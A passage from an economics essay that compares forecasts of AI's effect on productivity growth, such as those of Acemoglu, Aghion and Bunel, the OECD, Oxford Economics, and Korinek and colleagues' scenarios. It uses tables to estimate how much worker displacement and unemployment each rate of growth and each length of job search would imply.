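Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year, so the scenarios in the first two rows are impossible unless something else was sharply reducing productivity growth. Output per hour sets the tighter limit on displacement when savings are below about 28%, and TFP does when they are larger. Together, the two measures are consistent with machines replacing just under 4% of workers a year at most, and only if nothing except automation raised productivity.

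Factors other than AI also raised total factor productivity (TFP) growth, so the real figure for AI must be much lower. TFP growth also does not show whether AI replaced anyone. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that the formula gives the same gain whether AI does a task alone or helps a worker do it at the same cost.

The limit could also be too low, since other forces may be lowering TFP at the same time. If they subtracted 0.5 points a year, automation could have added 1.2 points instead of 0.7, and at savings of 30% the automated tasks would be worth 4% of GDP. Over the long run this correction seems to be small. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that all sources of TFP growth other than automation, including improvements in people's own productivity, together contributed about −0.1% a year in American private business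 since 1950. But that is an average over many decades, and the figure for a few years could be very different.

The productivity gains from automation also take time to arrive. When machines improve gradually, a firm switches to them as soon as they cost the same as the worker, so by Jones and Tonetti's reasoning the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their data. At 3 points a year, a machine that cost the same as the worker at first would cost about 14% less after five years and 26% less after ten.

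This year's TFP growth may therefore come mostly from tasks that machines took over years ago, and this year's displacement may hardly affect it. The formula is more reliable over a decade than over a year or two. The delay could be shorter for AI than for earlier machines, because a new model can be far cheaper than a worker on the day it comes out.

### Why forecasts from one formula differ tenfold

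Economists more often start with the formula's inputs and calculate productivity growth from them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got 6.8%. The inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool where readers can enter their own.

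| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the tasks' value | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6% of GDP, and the next two multiply to a saving of about 14%. Most of the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from how much work AI takes on. The gain rises to 4.3% if we use Aghion and Bunel's figures for only the first two rows and keep Acemoglu's for the rest.

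Acemoglu's estimate that AI could affect 20% of tasks matches a 2023 study by Eloundou and co-authors, who judged which tasks language models could speed up significantly. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study based on the abilities each job requires, which found that AI could affect about 60% of work in the United States. To use this figure, they had to assume that AI could affect a similar share of GDP.

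The share of tasks where AI would save money comes from research by Svanberg and co-authors on computer vision, such as using a camera to inspect goods. At the prices of the time, the technology was worth its cost to American firms in only 23% of the tasks it could do. Using that figure for a whole decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80%. Both approaches apply results about computer vision to systems that mostly handle text.

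The savings come from three experiments published in 2023. Customer service staff with an AI assistant became 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive later. The gain was 40% for professionals doing writing tasks and 56% for programmers. Acemoglu left out the programmers because he thought their task was too narrow, and his 27% is the average of 14% and 40%. Aghion and Bunel included the programmers and used the later figure for customer service. When they convert productivity gains to cost savings, they overstate the savings wherever a study measured output, because someone who produces 40% more per hour needs only 29% fewer hours for the same work.

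Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments tested easy tasks with a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no such measure, so AI has less to learn from. He therefore gives a second estimate of less than 0.53%.

### How the 2024 inputs have aged

These inputs describe an earlier generation of AI. The experiments tested assistants that suggested text or code to a person, whereas current systems can complete much longer tasks on their own. Korinek and colleagues cite research which found that users handed Claude a task, instead of working on it together, in about half of chat conversations and about three quarters of use through other companies' software.

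Their estimates for mid-2026 can be used to check Acemoglu's forecast against events. They estimate that AI can affect 14% of all tasks, weighted by pay, and assume that people use it for 10% of that work, or about 1.4% of all work. Where people use it, AI cuts costs by 26% to 36% (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms). With labour's share of income at 60%, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far.

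That is between two fifths and three fifths of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. It is still too little to see in national statistics, which fits Carollo and colleagues' finding that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small. The figure depends heavily on the 10%, which Korinek and colleagues chose by judgement. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, but only for some of their work.

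If AI does half of the 1.4% alone, it has taken over work equivalent to roughly 1.1 million American jobs. Most of that work is parts of many people's jobs, so the number of people who have lost a job could be much smaller.

### Newer forecasts

Most later forecasts are closer to Aghion and Bunel's than to Acemoglu's. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) applied Acemoglu's approach industry by industry to the G7 countries for the OECD. Their brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, projects smaller gains for Italy and Japan than for countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which specialise in finance and digital services and adopt AI faster. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied 65 American industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and put the gain at up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth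 a year. They note that Baumol's cost disease could reduce it, because AI helps knowledge-intensive services far more than manual work.

Two forecasts do not rely on studies of tasks. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London and his co-authors extrapolate from investment in software, data and other intangibles. Their central estimate is up to 1 point a year for the United States and 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk on the work. Aghion and Bunel made a second forecast from history. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom, so they expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Their forecast assumes that AI will raise growth as much as two of the most successful technologies in history did.

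Santaniello and Moroz (2026) of Oxford Economics expect AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over ten years. In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, they call this cautious and say that published estimates of the long-run gain range from about 1% to more than 12%. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) reports a much higher estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, which Anthropic based on data about how people use Claude.

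| Forecast | Measure | Added growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP, United States | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07–1.24) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Output per hour, US and UK | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Output per hour, Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | TFP, United States | Up to 0.9 |
| Haskel and co-authors | Labour productivity, US / Europe | Up to 1 / 0.3 |
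| Santaniello and Moroz | Productivity, United States | About 0.3 |
| Anthropic's usage data | Productivity, United States | 0.7–1.8 |

TFP growth figures are smaller than the equivalent figures for growth in output per hour. If labour's share of income is two thirds, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points of TFP growth corresponds to about 1 point of growth in output per hour, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points to about 0.1.

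Forecasts based on AI conversations are probably high because they assume very large time savings. Korinek and colleagues cite one such estimate that AI cuts the time a typical task takes by about 80%, far more than in experiments at real companies. A conversation does not record the time people spend checking and correcting the result afterwards.

### How much displacement each amount of growth implies

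Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They describe three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030 without assigning probabilities to them. Unlike the other forecasts, the scenarios cover displacement and unemployment as well as productivity.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
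| Share of work that involves AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of work that AI does alone | – | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | – | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

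In the substantial scenario, the share of work that AI does alone rises from about 1% in mid-2026 to 9% three and a half years later, or by about 2.3% of all work a year. Over that period, AI adds an average of 0.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over more than 7% of work a year and adds 3.7 points. In the modest scenario, the figures are 0.4% and 0.1 points. Each 1% of work that AI takes over thus comes with a third to half a point of TFP growth, though part of that growth is due to AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

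Judging by these scenarios, economists could easily miss the modest disruption in the productivity figures but not the extreme one. The substantial scenario would nearly double TFP growth, but it could still take several years of data to confirm the change. Unemployment would rise by less than one percentage point, so this disruption would be easier to see in labour's share of income, which would fall by four points in about four years.

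The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Slow productivity growth in 2026 therefore cannot show which of them, if any, the economy is following.

### Where the formula fails

Hulten's formula works best for small changes, but its error is moderate even in the extreme scenario, where it predicts a TFP gain of 14.4%, against 13.4% in the full model. The error becomes serious when AI makes some tasks extremely cheap while others remain bottlenecks.

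Suppose AI did a fifth of all work at no cost. If every product needed its tasks in fixed proportions, the same people and machines could produce at most 25% more, because they would still have to do the other four fifths. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy can partly substitute some tasks for others, which raises the limit to about 56%. In both cases, however good AI becomes at that fifth, output can exceed the limit only if other tasks are automated too.

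New products cause the opposite error, because the formula leaves out the value of a medicine or service that nobody could produce before. Much of the gain that executives reported to Baslandze and colleagues was of this kind. New products raise productivity without taking over anyone's tasks, so the reversed formula overstates displacement.

The formula also leaves out faster research, which Aghion and Bunel think could raise growth permanently instead of for a decade or so. Korinek and colleagues include it and find a small effect. In their extreme scenario, research spending in 2030 is about 32% (28 log points) higher than it would have been without AI. Using evidence from Bloom and colleagues that ideas are getting harder to find, they calculate that the extra spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but this would take decades, and the stock would be only 0.6%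 higher by 2030.

They regard this as a likely lower bound. In their model, AI affects research only by making the economy richer, so that research budgets grow with GDP. Any speedup from AI helping to develop better AI has to be included in the rate of improvement they choose for each scenario. The small effect is therefore weak evidence against the view that AI will accelerate its own development.

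### The case for explosive growth

Moll and Imas list predictions from people in the AI industry who expect growth far above these forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

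The argument for such rates is that labour would stop being scarce. An economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, that limit would disappear. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) describes simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% because workers compete with machines that can do all the same work.

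Growth of 18% a year would also require very productive capital or very high investment. If output depends only on machines, growth equals the share of output invested times output per dollar of capital, minus the depreciation rate. Korinek and colleagues put American capital at 3.5 times annual output, so $100 of capital produces about $29 of output a year. If the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is only about 2%. To reach 18%, the same $100 of capital would have to produce about $92 a year, or the economy would have to invest about 80% of its output.

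Replacing all human labour is therefore not enough by itself. Machines would also have to become about three times as productive for their cost, or their owners would have to reinvest nearly everything they earn. Computer chips have improved much faster than that, but power stations and factory buildings have not.

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want to reform such procedures where possible.

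They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. This gap resembles Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks, and it has lasted through two years of rapid progress. It could still disappear, since they tested particular models and plan to repeat the tests with better ones.

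If productivity grows only as fast as organisations can change, displacement is slowed too. An insurer that takes five years to redesign how it handles claims will also take five years to reduce its need for claims handlers. The argument is weaker for new companies, which can build their procedures around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals.

Faster progress in AI would not settle this dispute. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The typical respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with official and private medium-run forecasts of about 2.0%. Experts disagreed much more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

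### Whether mass unemployment requires huge productivity gains

In a March 2026 briefing, *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions*, Oxford Economics argues that mass unemployment is unlikely because AI would have to both bring huge productivity gains and replace workers more than it helps them. It accepts that AI might be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were.

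So-so automation is the obvious challenge to this argument. Suppose machines replace 10% of workers over five years, none of those workers finds another job, and output stays the same.

| Added growth (points a year) | Machines save 5% | Machines save 30% |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Output per hour | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Capital | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Oxford Economics is wrong if productivity means TFP, because with savings of 5%, unemployment could rise by ten percentage points with little change in TFP growth. But output per hour would grow by an extra 2.1 percentage points a year, more than in any of the technology booms that Syverson describes. Capital would also have to grow more than twice as fast as it did in the United States in 2024–25. Mass unemployment from so-so automation would therefore be easy to see in output per hour and capital growth, but not in TFP, which economists usually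 treat as the measure of technology.

Weak demand could bring mass unemployment with smaller productivity gains. If machines replaced 5% of workers and those workers then spent less, other firms might lay off another 5%. Only the first round of layoffs would raise output per hour, which would grow by an extra 1 percentage point a year, as in an ordinary boom. Oxford Economics replies that governments and central banks would probably respond to rising unemployment and low inflation with more spending and lower interest rates. That should help people who lost their jobs because customers stopped buying, but it would do less for people who lack the skills for the jobs on offer.

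The firm has since modelled a disruptive case itself. In Santaniello and Moroz's "AI Disruption" scenario, large TFP gains come with lasting unemployment because displaced workers struggle to move into new roles. World GDP grows by 2.8% a year in the 2030s, somewhat faster than the 2.4% in their main forecast but slower than the roughly 3% they expect if AI spreads quickly and mostly helps workers.

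Workers can also lose a lot of income without huge productivity gains. Korinek and colleagues describe a variant of their substantial scenario in which AI mostly replaces people and creates no new tasks for them, and capital is slow to expand. GDP in 2030 is 7.2% higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. Fully compensating people in the occupations that AI affects would take 84% of the gain. By the formula, AI adds only about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth over the six years to 2030.

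### How fast the labour market can absorb displaced workers

In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson notes that past general-purpose technologies raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade or two, and that the economy easily absorbed any effect on total employment. A rise of 5 to 10 points a year would be unprecedented for a whole economy, and he thinks it might be more than the economy could adapt to.

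Nobody knows what would happen if productivity growth rose by between 1.5 and 5 percentage points. Growth of 4–5% a year, which Moll and Imas consider reasonable, implies a rise of about 2 to 3 points. The substantial scenario also falls within the range in its final year.

Unemployment also depends on how long displaced people take to find work. If the same share of workers loses jobs to machines every year, then

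added unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced each year × years needed to find a new job

Korinek and colleagues use three months as the normal length of a job search. They also asked 10,980 American adults how long someone displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation, and the median answer was about eight months.

| Workers displaced each year | Added growth in output per hour (points) | Added unemployment after 3-month searches (points) | After 8-month searches | After 2-year searches |
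|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

No single rate of productivity growth marks the point at which job losses become a crisis, because the effect on unemployment also depends on how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. If they take three months, displacing even 5% of workers a year would add less to unemployment than an ordinary recession. If they take two years, displacing 2% a year would cause a serious crisis, although output per hour would grow only slightly faster than in past booms.

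Job searches could well become longer. In the data that Korinek and colleagues use, 28% of unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside office and professional work, but only 10% of managers and professionals do. If AI reduces demand for most kinds of office work at once, many professionals would have to leave office and professional work, which few of them do now. They would also be competing with one another before other industries had created enough jobs for them.

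AI could hurt workers even if unemployment stayed low. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if pay adjusts immediately, unemployment among office and professional workers is only 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than they would have been without AI. If pay hardly adjusts, wages are 3% higher, but unemployment reaches 24%. Output differs little between the two cases. It is 37% higher than it would have been without AI in the first case and 29% higher in the second.
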